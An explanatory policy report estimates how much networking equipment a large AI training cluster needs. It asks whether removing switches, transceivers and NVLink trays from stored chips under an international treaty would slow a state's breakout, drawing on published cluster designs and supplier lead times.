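# Networking equipment as a limit on reviving stored AI chips

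## Why would networking equipment matter for stored AI chips?

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, joined by a dense network of switches, network cards and cables so that they work as one machine. Several research groups have proposed international treaties that would halt the largest training runs, but no such treaty exists. One could leave its members with more AI chips than they had permitted uses for, and some of the surplus might go into guarded storage. A state that later took its chips out of storage would need a network before it could train a large model, but the proposals published so far mostly concern the chips and cover the network only briefly.

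Chips in a warehouse cannot train a model until they have electricity, cooling and connections to one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of chips that are visibly idle because they are stacked on a table instead of mounted in server racks. It is harder to estimate how long they would stay idle if the state had a building, power and cooling ready and lacked only the network.

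### What the chips do and what they exchange

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is the multiplication of large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores specialised for this multiplication, attached to fast memory. Accelerators differ a good deal in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

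One H100 is still far too slow to train a large model by itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would take two years to reach that limit. At the same speed per chip, one H100 would take about 32 years, and ten thousand would take little more than a day if no chip ever had to wait for another. A single H100 also has too little memory. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Developers therefore spread both the model and the work over many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes "large-scale" use to mean thousands of AI chips running for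 several months.

The proviso about waiting is where the network comes in. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many GPUs, divides a training step into three parts. The model first processes some examples and produces outputs. A backward pass then computes gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Finally the software adjusts the parameters. With many chips, something has to cross between them during every step, and what crosses depends on how the developer has divided the job. *How to Scale Your Model* lists four main methods:

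- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the examples.
- Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer of the model.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips.
- Expert parallelism spreads out specialised sub-networks, of which the model uses only a few at a time.

Developers usually combine them.

Data parallelism is the easiest to quantify. The groups must average their gradients before updating, or their copies of the model will drift apart. In most of the main training run for Llama 3.1 405B, each copy occupied 128 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a step took 6.2 seconds and that each group had to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step and receive the same amount. Averaged over the step, that is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction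 for the group, or roughly one gigabyte per second for each chip.

The traffic comes in bursts, although its average rate looks undemanding for a port running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, a common speed in clusters of this kind. Chips finish their calculations and send data at the same time, then wait for the slowest transfer. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes bursts of a few to tens of megabytes that complete in about 100 microseconds on the newest networks, so that a small delay on one path holds up every chip that depends on it. The other ways of dividing a model add more traffic.

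### From one chip to another

The networking fabric is the switches, network cards, transceivers and cables that let accelerators exchange data as one machine. Its scale-up network connects the accelerators in one server or rack with very fast links. Nvidia's version is called NVLink. Its scale-out network joins servers or racks across a data centre, and usually runs on InfiniBand, a standard used in supercomputers, or on a tuned form of Ethernet, the standard that also connects office computers.

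GPUs can exchange data much faster within a server or rack than over the scale-out network. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, each GPU in an eight-H100 server can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in that server, but the whole server can send only 400 gigabytes per second to the outside. That is 50 per GPU, a ninth of the speed inside the server. Developers therefore keep the heaviest exchanges inside the server or rack and send the rest over the scale-out network.

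Suppose an accelerator has computed a batch of gradients that another accelerator, in a server across the hall, needs. A network card in the first server splits the data into packets and addresses them. A finger-sized plug-in module called an optical transceiver then turns the electrical signal into pulses of light and sends them down a glass fibre. At the other end, a second transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal for a switch, which reads each packet's address and forwards it through the right port. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* charts this first part of the route, from chip to network card to "leaf" switch, for the main accelerators on the market.

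A leaf switch directly connects only the servers plugged into it. To reach other servers, packets go up to a "spine" switch, which connects the leaves, and then down through another leaf. The network manufacturer Juniper traces this route in its design guide. The packets then enter the receiving server through its network card. If all four links are optical, the data passes through eight transceivers. Very large clusters can add a third tier of switches, which adds more links.

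The network's layout determines how much removing a given part disables a cluster. Removing the network cards or leaf switches isolates each server or rack. If only the spine switches are removed, servers under the same leaf switch can still work together, so the cluster splits into groups that can each run a smaller job.

### What a treaty might do with surplus chips

A treaty that halted large training runs could deal with surplus accelerators in three ways. It could require their destruction. It could let owners keep using them under inspection for permitted work, mainly running existing models. Or it could put them in sealed storage, where they would be kept switched off and monitored by seals, cameras or inspectors so that others would notice any removal or use.

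Nuclear inspectors have long used seals. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's count of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at sites around the world. For AI chips, they prefer monitored use and propose powering hardware off only where monitoring cannot give enough assurance.

These choices differ most in what happens if a state leaves the treaty. Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for the period between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. A question about hardware needs a narrower definition, the time from a state's first step to break the treaty until it can run training of a stated size. That first step may be secret. If a state secretly bought switches for a year before cutting any seals, its breakout time would be long, but the other members might get only a few weeks' warning.

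Destroying chips makes breakout slow, because the state must make or buy new ones. But the owner loses everything the chips could have done, so Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra time is clearly worth this loss. Sealed chips can still be used, which makes them both valuable and dangerous. Breaking the seal only raises an alarm, so the remaining delay is the time the state needs to get the chips running.

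Networking equipment might add to that delay at a modest cost. The nearest published idea is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes arranging chips in small groups, 128 in its worked example, with fast links inside each group and links of about one megabit per second between groups. Such a slow link can carry the text going in and out of a trained model, but not the gradients exchanged during training. Inspectors could check the wiring in person or with cameras, without seeing anyone's code. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that five of the eight treaty and verification proposals it compares include restrictions on bandwidth or latency.

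The MIRI catalogue also notes the weakness of the idea, which is that a state that changed its policy could restore the fast links very easily. That is true if the fast switches are still in the building. If they had been removed under the treaty, along with the transceivers and cables, the state would have to find enough replacements to connect a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

### Five premises

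The case for removing the fabric from stored chips needs five things to be true.

1. A state cannot train a large model on the stored accelerators without a networking fabric.
2. The treaty can keep the fabric apart from the chips.
3. The state would need a long time to replace it.
4. Nothing else that the state lacks would hold it up for longer.
5. Inspectors can verify that the state has no replacement hidden away.

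Each of them can fail while the other four hold.

Whether a state needs the network fabric depends on how much training it wants to do and how long it is willing to wait. As a network gets worse, it slows training before it makes training impossible. Nvidia claims in *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* that standard Ethernet would deliver about 60 per cent of its possible data throughput in a large AI cluster, compared with 95 per cent for the version Nvidia sells. Even if Nvidia's figures are right, many governments would accept that handicap. Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication, and a state under treaty restrictions would have good reason to use them.

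Scale-out networking equipment is easy to store apart from the chips, because the switches are separate boxes and the transceivers pull out by hand. The scale-up network is harder to separate. Nvidia builds the NVLink "spine" of its recent systems, which has more than 5,000 cables, into the rack itself, so removing it would mean taking apart the product that the owner hoped to preserve. A rack stored whole comes out as a working machine with dozens of tightly linked accelerators, and one such rack already exceeds the 16 H100-equivalents above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. The argument therefore applies mostly to the scale-out network, and a treaty that relied on this argument would have to tolerate small clusters that the state could restart as soon as it had power.

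How slowly a state could replace the fabric depends on lead time and then installation time, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Lead time runs from order to delivery and consists of queue time, spent waiting behind other customers' orders, and production time, when the maker builds and tests the equipment. Khashab and colleagues, who work largely at Nvidia and have installed many of these networks, call the fabric "perhaps the most challenging part" of a new cluster to get running quickly. Technicians must connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, some of which turn out to be faulty, and dust from the building site can spoil a connector.

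But the same engineers note that Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, reached full capacity in four months. If a well-supplied firm can do that, installation alone gives the other treaty members a few extra months at most. A longer delay has to come from lead times or from suppliers refusing to sell.

The premise about other hold-ups matters because a state would work on all its shortages at once. Say that new switches and transceivers take six months to arrive, and that power and cooling for the same site take nine. The missing fabric then adds nothing to breakout time, unless fitting it takes longer than the work it has to wait for. With power ready in two months, it adds four. (The figures are only an illustration.)

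In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put the power demand of Colossus at about 300 megawatts in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. They expect power to be the main constraint on the growth of such systems, but their forecast is about building ever larger sites. A state that had sealed its chips inside their old data centre might still have the grid connection and cooling plant, and the network could well take the longest to restore. Chips moved to a warehouse would need power, cooling and a network again. Where the treaty puts the chips may therefore matter as much as what it does with the switches.

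Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a sealed hall contains no switches, but they would find it much harder to show that the state has none elsewhere. AI chips have already proved hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, searching public sources for large sites, had located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They also conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, largely because of the cooling equipment outside. Switches stored in boxes draw no power and need no cooling, so satellites could not find them this way. Ordinary data centres also use Ethernet, so a government could have an innocent explanation for owning many switches.

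## How much networking equipment does a large training cluster need?

The amount of networking equipment a cluster needs depends mainly on how many accelerators it has and how many ports fit on one switch. Builders usually arrange the switches as a tree with two or three tiers, a layout derived from a telephone network Charles Clos designed in the 1950s. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) adapted this layout to data centres that use identical, fairly cheap switches. Its formulas still give the size of an AI cluster's network.

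Suppose each switch has k ports, and every accelerator must be able to send at its port's full speed whatever the others are doing. Each leaf switch then needs as many links to spine switches as to servers, so it uses k/2 ports for each. Each spine switch uses one port to connect to each leaf, so the network can have at most k leaves. With k/2 accelerators on each leaf, two tiers can serve up to k²/2 accelerators. With 64-port switches, that is 2,048 accelerators, connected by 64 leaf switches and 32 spine switches.

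A third tier of switches lets the network serve more accelerators. The builder groups k/2 leaves and k/2 spines into a pod, which serves k²/4 accelerators, and reserves half the ports on each spine for links to core switches, which connect the pods. Each core switch has one link to every pod, so the network can have k pods and serve k³/4 accelerators. The pods contain k² switches and the core adds k²/4, for a total of 5k²/4.

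For clusters that do not fill the tree, the number of switch ports can be estimated from the number of accelerators. Each accelerator uses one port on a leaf switch, and each further tier adds one full-speed link per accelerator, with a port at both ends. An accelerator therefore needs three switch ports in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one. *RailX* (2025), a proposal for a cheaper kind of network, uses the three-tier ratio for Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, with five ports' worth of switching and three links for each GPU.

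### The reference cluster

A full three-tier tree of 64-port switches is a convenient worked example, called the reference cluster here. It connects 65,536 accelerators, each with one 400 Gbit/s port to the scale-out network.

| Part | Number | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Network card ports | 65,536 | 1 |
| Leaf switches | 2,048 | 0.03 |
| Spine switches | 2,048 | 0.03 |
| Core switches | 1,024 | 0.02 |
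| All switches | 5,120 | 0.08 |
| Links from servers to leaves | 65,536 | 1 |
| Links between switches | 131,072 | 2 |
| Transceiver ends between switches | 262,144 | 4 |
| Transceiver ends on server links, if optical | 131,072 | 2 |

A "transceiver end" is one end of one optical link. The links between switches are usually too long for copper, so their 262,144 ends are hard to avoid. A server link can use copper if the leaf switch is in the same rack or the next one. Several recent designs use optics for server links too, which brings the total to 393,216 ends, or six per accelerator.

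The Chinese company DeepSeek published the same totals in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which compares several network layouts. It lists the three-tier tree at 65,536 endpoints, 5,120 switches and 131,072 links, counting only links between switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, shows the same network with 800 Gbit/s ports. The network has 64 pods, each with 32 leaf switches, and 32 network cards per leaf switch.

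That agreement only confirms the arithmetic. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a design guide for clusters that the company sells, is better evidence that builders follow it. For 16,384 GPUs, the guide specifies 512 leaf, 512 spine and 256 core switches. That is exactly a quarter of the reference cluster's switches for a quarter of its accelerators.

The table leaves out some equipment that real clusters have. Nvidia's *Major Components*, a parts list for a cluster of 127 eight-GPU servers, includes 48 switches for traffic between GPUs, plus 16 switches and over 600 transceivers for a separate storage network and 16 Ethernet switches for management. A state in a hurry could probably make do with much simpler storage and management networks, so the omission matters less for breakout than it would for ordinary purchasing.

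The size of the cluster matters far more. DeepSeek used only 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs to train V3, which would have exceeded the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A two-tier tree network for 2,048 GPUs needs 96 switches and at most 8,192 transceiver ends, and Zhao and colleagues put its cost at $9 million. A state that wanted only to repeat V3 would need about a fiftieth of the reference cluster's switches, and thousands of transceivers instead of hundreds of thousands.

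### Ways to use fewer parts

Even a full-size cluster can use fewer parts than the parts list gives. The easiest saving is in the transceivers, because one plug-in module can serve two links. Nvidia's parts list has 2,040 cables for traffic between GPUs, and so 4,080 cable ends, but only 1,536 modules in the switches and 508 in the servers. If the reference cluster did the same throughout, its 393,216 ends would need 196,608 modules, or three per accelerator. Two correct estimates of how many transceivers a cluster needs can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether each module serves one link or two.

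The modules are also not all interchangeable. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, the cheaper multi-mode type reaches about 50 metres, while single-mode types reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres and can cost 2.5 times as much. All 2,044 modules on Nvidia's list use multi-mode fibre, which suits a compact cluster of about a thousand GPUs. A state could not count on the same modules to connect equipment across a factory-sized building.

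Larger switches reduce the number of boxes. The switches in a design guide from the network manufacturer Cisco (2026) can run as 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 128 ports at 400. With 128 ports per switch, the reference cluster needs 2,560 switches instead of 5,120. The number of links stays the same, because the tree still has three tiers. To serve 65,536 accelerators with only two tiers, a switch would need at least 363 ports, and even the 144-port model that SiliconANGLE (2025) described when Nvidia announced it would reach only 10,368. (That model has its optics built in, so it would replace many of the loose modules as well.)

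Builders connect more accelerators without adding a tier of switches by dividing each port into slower ones. A switch that handles 51.2 terabits per second can serve 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 512 ports at 100 Gbit/s. Araujo and colleagues split each accelerator's 800 Gbit/s connection into eight 100 Gbit/s connections and run each to a separate network, or plane. With 512 ports per switch, two tiers are enough for 131,072 accelerators. They calculate that this design needs two-thirds as many optics and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network.

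The reference cluster has 400 Gbit/s ports, so it would need four planes at 100 Gbit/s each. Each plane would have 256 leaves and 128 spines. The four planes would have 1,536 switches in total, less than a third of the original number. Khashab and colleagues describe a similar four-plane Nvidia design, in which unpowered "shuffle boxes" sort the fibres and reduce the cabling.

The network card has to spread its traffic evenly over the planes and handle packets that arrive out of order, which not every card can do. DeepSeek's engineers wanted this arrangement for V3 but found that Nvidia's ConnectX-7 cards did not fully support it. Accelerators stored with cards of that generation might need new cards as well as new switches.

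DeepSeek avoided the problem without new cards. Each of the eight GPUs in a server joins a different plane, and data that has to change planes first crosses the server's internal NVLink connections. With 64-port switches, this network can connect up to 16,384 GPUs using 768 switches, while a three-tier tree would need 1,280. When the company trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, it processed 272.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day on this network and 272.5 billion on a conventional single-plane network, a difference within measurement error. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster whose builders chose a related layout because it needed fewer switches. They accepted that software would run slightly slower if it did not keep most traffic within a plane.

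The remaining option is to give up full bandwidth between distant parts of the cluster. Engineers call a network "oversubscribed" when the servers below a tier can send more data than its upward links can carry. Al-Fares and colleagues reported ratios from 2.5:1 to 8:1 in ordinary data centres in 2008. Large AI clusters use oversubscribed networks too. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's network for Llama 3 had a ratio of 7:1 between its large zones, and that Meta lowered this to 2.8:1 for the successor network.

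If the reference cluster had a 7:1 ratio at the top, each spine switch could use 56 ports downward and 8 upward. The cluster would then need roughly 1,170 spines and 150 core switches, and the number of links between switches would fall from 131,072 to about 75,000.

| Design for 65,536 accelerators | Switches | Transceiver ends per accelerator, server links included |
|---|---|---|
| 64-port switches, three tiers | 5,120 | 6 |
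| The same, with a 7:1 ratio at the top | about 3,370 | 4.3 |
| 128-port switches, three tiers | 2,560 | 6 |
| 128-port switches split into 512 slower ports, two tiers, four planes | 1,536 | 4 |

(These are calculations from the formulas, and the last row counts optics by capacity, so that four links at 100 Gbit/s equal one at 400.)

The number of switches varies by a factor of more than three, but the number of optics never falls below two-thirds of the original. A state that could get the latest switches would need far fewer switches, but it would still need a quarter of a million transceiver ends. Copper server links would halve that figure in the four-plane design. A state could reduce these numbers further by training on a much thinner network, but how much further is a separate question.

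### NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384

The count so far covers only the scale-out network. The scale-up network can contain even more parts, and Nvidia and Huawei have built theirs very differently.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 GPUs. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and four network cards, and nine NVLink switch trays (Nvidia, 2025). In the newer GB300 version, according to Cisco, each switch tray holds two switch chips, so the rack has 18, and each switch chip connects to every GPU. Nvidia's chief executive said at the launch that the NVLink spine has about 5,000 copper cables with a total length of two miles, according to SemiAnalysis's coverage. Copper works over the short distances within a rack, so the scale-up network contains no optical transceivers.

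Optical links connect the racks to one another. Cisco's guide gives a complete count for 16 racks of the GB300 version, or 1,152 GPUs. With two planes, they need 82 switches, 4,608 cables and 4,608 transceiver modules at 800 Gbit/s. That is four modules per GPU, even though the network has only two tiers. Another 12 switches of the same model carry storage and other outside traffic.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has more switch chips than accelerators. It joins 384 Ascend 910 accelerators into one scale-up network that fills 16 racks. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each of the 48 servers has eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Each of those switch chips has 16 links to a second tier of 112 switch chips, which have 48 ports each and occupy four racks of their own. The system therefore has 448 switch chips, with 336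 in the servers and 112 outside them.

The distances between racks are too long for copper at these speeds, so Huawei used optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gbit/s in one system, or 18 per accelerator, and attributes 14 of the 18 to the scale-up network. The other four are presumably for scale-out, and would match a two-tier network with optical server links.

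At 18 transceivers per chip, 65,536 Ascend chips would need about 1.2 million, six times as many as the reference cluster would need with dual-port modules. The same analysts estimate that each chip is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so the gap is even wider for equal computing capacity. Stored Huawei systems would be much harder to restore without optics than stored Nvidia racks, although a Huawei server cut off from the second tier would still have eight linked accelerators.

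### The largest published networks

Companies rarely publish a full parts list for their biggest clusters. The closest thing is the account by Araujo and colleagues of the machines on which OpenAI trains its leading models. One of them links GB200 GPUs through 800 Gbit/s network cards, with each connection split over four planes and two tiers of switches. The authors describe training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. At full bandwidth, two tiers for 75,000 such GPUs would take about 3,500 switches of the 51.2-terabit class. (This is a calculation from the port ratio. The authors write only that each of their supercomputers has "many thousands of switches".)

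Their operating records also show that a cluster can run with parts missing. During the 75,000-GPU job, engineers had to reboot second-tier switches four times. In the case they describe in detail, throughput dipped briefly when the switch failed, then recovered before the switch came back. They now leave many faulty links between switches in service because the network cards route traffic around them. Faults in the connections next to the servers are more disruptive. When one transceiver on a leaf switch flickered during the 50,000-GPU job, the whole job lost about a quarter of its speed for a minute.

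Meta spreads more than 100,000 GPUs over several buildings. Si and colleagues describe three layers of switches in each building: one for the rack, one for a zone of many racks, and one that joins the zones. The top layers of all the buildings connect directly to one another. Meta can add buildings over time, so a state that copied the design could start training in one building before it had the equipment for the rest.

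### What the network costs

In published estimates, the network is a modest part of the total cost. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the reference cluster's network costs $491 million, or about $7,500 per accelerator, compared with $4,390 for a two-tier network. They used a costing method from an earlier academic paper, and actual prices vary with the market. *RailX* estimates that a three-tier scale-out network for NVL72 racks adds 21.9 per cent to the cost. If that percentage is relative to the cost of everything else in the cluster, the network is about 18 per cent of the total. The two estimates would agree if an accelerator and its share of the server cost about $34,000, although the network in *RailX* is twice as fast.

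Because the network makes up a small share of a cluster's cost, an owner who gave it up and kept the accelerators would keep most of the cluster's value. A government could also afford to replace the network if it could find a seller.

### What stays attached in storage

The cluster's parts list shows what a state would need if it had only accelerators. The parts it would actually lack depend on the form in which the chips were stored. Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed can also be used to calculate how long the largest group of chips still connected to each other would take to reach their proposed limit of 10^24 operations.

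| Form of storage | Network parts that stay with the chips | Largest connected group | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose module | None for Nvidia; a built-in network interface for Huawei | 1 | 32 years |
| Eight-chip board | Scale-up switches on the board | 8 | 4 years |
| NVL72 rack | NVLink switches, copper cables and network cards | 72 | about 10 weeks |
| Data hall without its core switches | All of the above, plus leaves, spines and their optics | 1,024 | 11 days |
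| Data hall sealed complete | Everything | 65,536 | about 4 hours |

(The times assume H100s, except for the NVL72, which counts as roughly 165 H100-equivalents. They ignore delays, faults and the limits of each chip's memory.)

A loose module is an accelerator and its memory on a small carrier, without a server around it. Its NVLink circuits have nothing to connect to. A state would need boards, servers, power supplies and network cards before switches became its main worry. Huawei's chip is a partial exception. Zuo and colleagues show that it includes its own interface to the scale-out network, so it does not need a separate network card.

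Eight-chip boards are common in Nvidia's older servers and come with the NVLink switches soldered on. The network cards are separate. An H200 server that Cisco (2025) describes uses eight of them, one per GPU, for traffic to other servers. Inspectors could remove these cards and store them elsewhere, so that anyone rebuilding the reference cluster would also have to obtain 65,536 network cards. Eight H100s are below the monitoring threshold of Scher and colleagues, so a treaty might allow these boards.

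An NVL72 rack is harder to make harmless. Its network cards are part of the compute trays, and the scale-up network comes with the rack. A state with 911 such racks would have as many GPUs as the reference cluster and would lack only the switches, transceivers and fibre outside the racks. However, the NVLink switches sit in nine separate trays that plug into the cable spine at the back of the rack when slid in, so inspectors could in principle remove these trays and leave the spine in place. That would reduce the largest connected group from 72 GPUs to the four in a compute tray, but it would require storing 8,199 switch trays for the 911 racks.

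Huawei's system is easier to split up, because the whole second tier of its scale-up network is in four separate racks. Removing those racks would leave 48 servers, each with eight connected accelerators.

If a data hall were sealed in place, the treaty would determine which networking equipment stays. Removing only the 1,024 core switches takes the least work, but each of the 64 remaining pods could pass the limit on its own in under two weeks. If the 2,048 spine switches were also removed, the largest connected group would be the 32 accelerators on one leaf switch, which would need about a year to pass the limit. Removing the leaf switches as well would leave only the links inside each server. To reconnect the cluster, the state would then need all 5,120 switches or one of the leaner designs. The fibre in the ceiling and under the floor could stay in all three cases, which would save the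 state much of the cabling work.

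## Who makes the switches, network cards and cables, and how long do orders take?

A state that wanted to reconnect its stored accelerators could seek Ethernet switches from at least eight established makers. But only a handful of companies design the chips inside those switches, and most of them use the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The state would in practice need Nvidia for NVLink and InfiniBand equipment.

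| Part | Main suppliers | Can another maker's product replace it? | Latest public waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch chip | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco; Huawei and Centec in China | Only by changing the whole switch | None |
| Finished Ethernet switch | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, HPE, Huawei, H3C, Celestica, Accton | Usually | 3 to 9 months for general-purpose models |
| InfiniBand switch | Nvidia | Not in practice | None |
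| Network card | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Intel | Usually, on Ethernet | None |
| NVLink switch tray and cable spine | Nvidia and its contractors | No | None |
| Copper cable | Amphenol, Molex, TE Connectivity, Luxshare and others | Yes | None |
| Optical fibre | Corning, Prysmian, YOFC and others | Yes | None |

("None" means that no figure for 2026 is public.)

### Switch chips

The switch chip does the actual forwarding, and its total capacity limits how many ports the finished switch can have. The reference cluster's switches, with 64 ports at 400 Gbit/s, need a chip that handles 25.6 terabits per second. Broadcom, the largest independent seller, announced one in 2019. Its Tomahawk 6 handles about four times as much. With that chip the reference cluster would need only 768 switches, arranged as two planes of two tiers each. (This is a calculation that assumes 512 ports of 200 Gbit/s per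 switch.)

Broadcom said on its September 2026 earnings call that nearly all the large cloud companies that design accelerators with it use its Tomahawk 6 chip, and that some other large cloud companies do too (transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). One analyst had heard that the chip was "almost sold out". The executive who answered did not address this, and Broadcom gave no lead time.

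Broadcom said that demand for its AI chips in fiscal 2027 exceeds the roughly $115 billion worth for which it has secured supply. That total covers accelerators as well as networking, and accelerators made up 73 per cent of its AI revenue in the latest quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) also quotes the chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but that customers might not deploy the chips on time. Some of these customers may therefore have more trouble getting finished data centres than getting chips.

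Marvell and Cisco design switch chips too, as Morgan (2026) notes in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*. Nvidia makes its Spectrum chips mainly for its own switches. In China, Huawei designs chips for its own equipment, and Centec sells its own to other switch makers.

### Finished switches

Most switch companies leave assembly to contract manufacturers, many of them in Asia. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts worldwide sales of data-centre Ethernet switches at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. Nvidia had 21.5 per cent of those sales and Arista 20.7 per cent. Cisco had about 18 per cent, calculated from its $4.5 billion in total switch revenue, of which 60.5 per cent came from outside data centres. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* (2026) also lists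 Accton, Celestica, HPE, H3C and Huawei among the firms that stand to gain most from growing demand.

The reference cluster is a small order in a market of this size. Zhao and colleagues estimated the cost of its whole network, including optics, at $491 million, less than 5 per cent of what buyers spent on data-centre switches alone in that quarter. Nearly 70 per cent of that spending went on ports of 200 Gbit/s or faster, which are roughly the class of equipment the cluster needs. A willing supplier could probably fill the order from existing production, and the wait would depend mostly on the buyer's place in the queue.

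There are fewer independent sources than brands, however. Arista relies on one predominant supplier of switch chips. Lerner and Aragon (2026) note in *Market Guide for Data Center Switching*, a report from the research firm Gartner, that Cisco now supports Nvidia's Spectrum-X chips in some of its switches and that Dell resells Nvidia's switches. If Broadcom and Nvidia both refused to supply a country, most Western brands would have little to offer it.

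Chinese companies also sell fast switches. According to 中财网's *Arista亮丽财报点燃800G交换机投资热潮* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, Ruijie has delivered 800 Gbit/s switches in volume, and H3C has launched a 51.2-terabit model with built-in optics. Chinese-branded switches may still contain foreign chips, so these products don't show that China could manage without imports.

Ethernet switches from different makers can work in the same network because they follow common standards. Many of them can also run the same software. Lerner and Aragon estimate that more than 2,500 organisations use SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches that Microsoft originally developed. Mixing equipment from different makers is harder in an AI cluster, where switches and network cards work together to avoid congestion and each maker has its own methods. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry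 group, is writing common specifications for this. Until those are widely used, a state that bought whatever it could find would probably lose some speed and spend longer on tuning.

But it could not simply take switches from ordinary offices and server rooms. For general-purpose data centres, Lerner and Aragon recommend switches with 25 and 100 Gbit/s ports, which are at most a quarter as fast as each accelerator's port in the reference cluster.

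### NVLink and InfiniBand

The NVLink ports on an Nvidia GPU need Nvidia switches. Lerner and Aragon describe two emerging alternatives for scale-up networks, UALink and Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet. Both are for accelerators designed to use them, so neither can replace a missing switch tray in an NVL72 rack.

The NVLink switch tray is an unusually good part to remove, if inspectors can do so without damaging the rack, because only Nvidia could replace the 8,199 trays that a cluster of the reference size would need. Nvidia sells the trays as parts of complete racks and publishes no separate lead time for them. Connector specialists, notably the American company Amphenol, build the cable spine behind the trays to Nvidia's design, so a replacement for a damaged spine would also be hard to get from other suppliers.

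InfiniBand is an open standard, but Nvidia has had no serious rival in fast InfiniBand switches since it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. Morgan writes that many supercomputing laboratories and "more than a few AI centers" may still prefer InfiniBand. Lerner and Aragon expect Ethernet to carry over 65 per cent of generative AI workloads by 2029.

A cluster built on InfiniBand depends less on Nvidia than an NVL72 rack does. Many of Nvidia's network cards, including common versions of the ConnectX-7, can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet. A state that could not get InfiniBand switches could set these cards to Ethernet and look for Ethernet switches, although some of its old transceivers and cables might not work with the new switches.

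### Network cards, copper and fibre

If the network cards had been removed from the servers under the treaty, a state could look for new ones from Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD or Intel, which all sell fast Ethernet cards. Some cloud companies also design their own. Another maker's card will usually work if it fits the server's slot and has suitable software for moving data directly between accelerators. No maker has published a 2026 lead time for cards.

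Copper cables are probably the easiest part to replace. Many firms, including several in China, make the "passive" type, which has no signal-processing chips. "Active" copper cables reach further but contain chips that restore the signal, so they also depend on chip supply. Lead times for either type are not public.

Optical fibre comes from a fairly large number of manufacturers in the United States, Europe, Japan and China. In Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar* (2025), a manager at the American glassmaker Corning says that Meta's planned million-GPU campus in Louisiana will take 8 million miles of fibre. At the same eight miles per GPU, the reference cluster would need over 500,000 miles. A single hall should need much less than that, because the GPUs would be closer together.

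Fierce Network described supply at Corning as tight in late 2025 but gave no waiting time. Corning and Nvidia have since planned to expand American manufacturing of optical connections tenfold, according to *英伟达AI版图再扩张* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news article. The shortage of transceivers, which sit at the ends of the fibre, is more serious. IEEE ComSoc reports that demand for fast data-centre optics exceeds supply by roughly 30 per cent.

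### How long buyers wait in 2026

Lerner and Aragon give the best public estimate of lead times for finished switches. They expect enterprises that buy general-purpose data-centre switches to wait three to nine months through mid-2027, up from one to two months in mid-2025. But later in the guide they put the increase itself at three to nine months, which would mean a total wait of four to eleven months.

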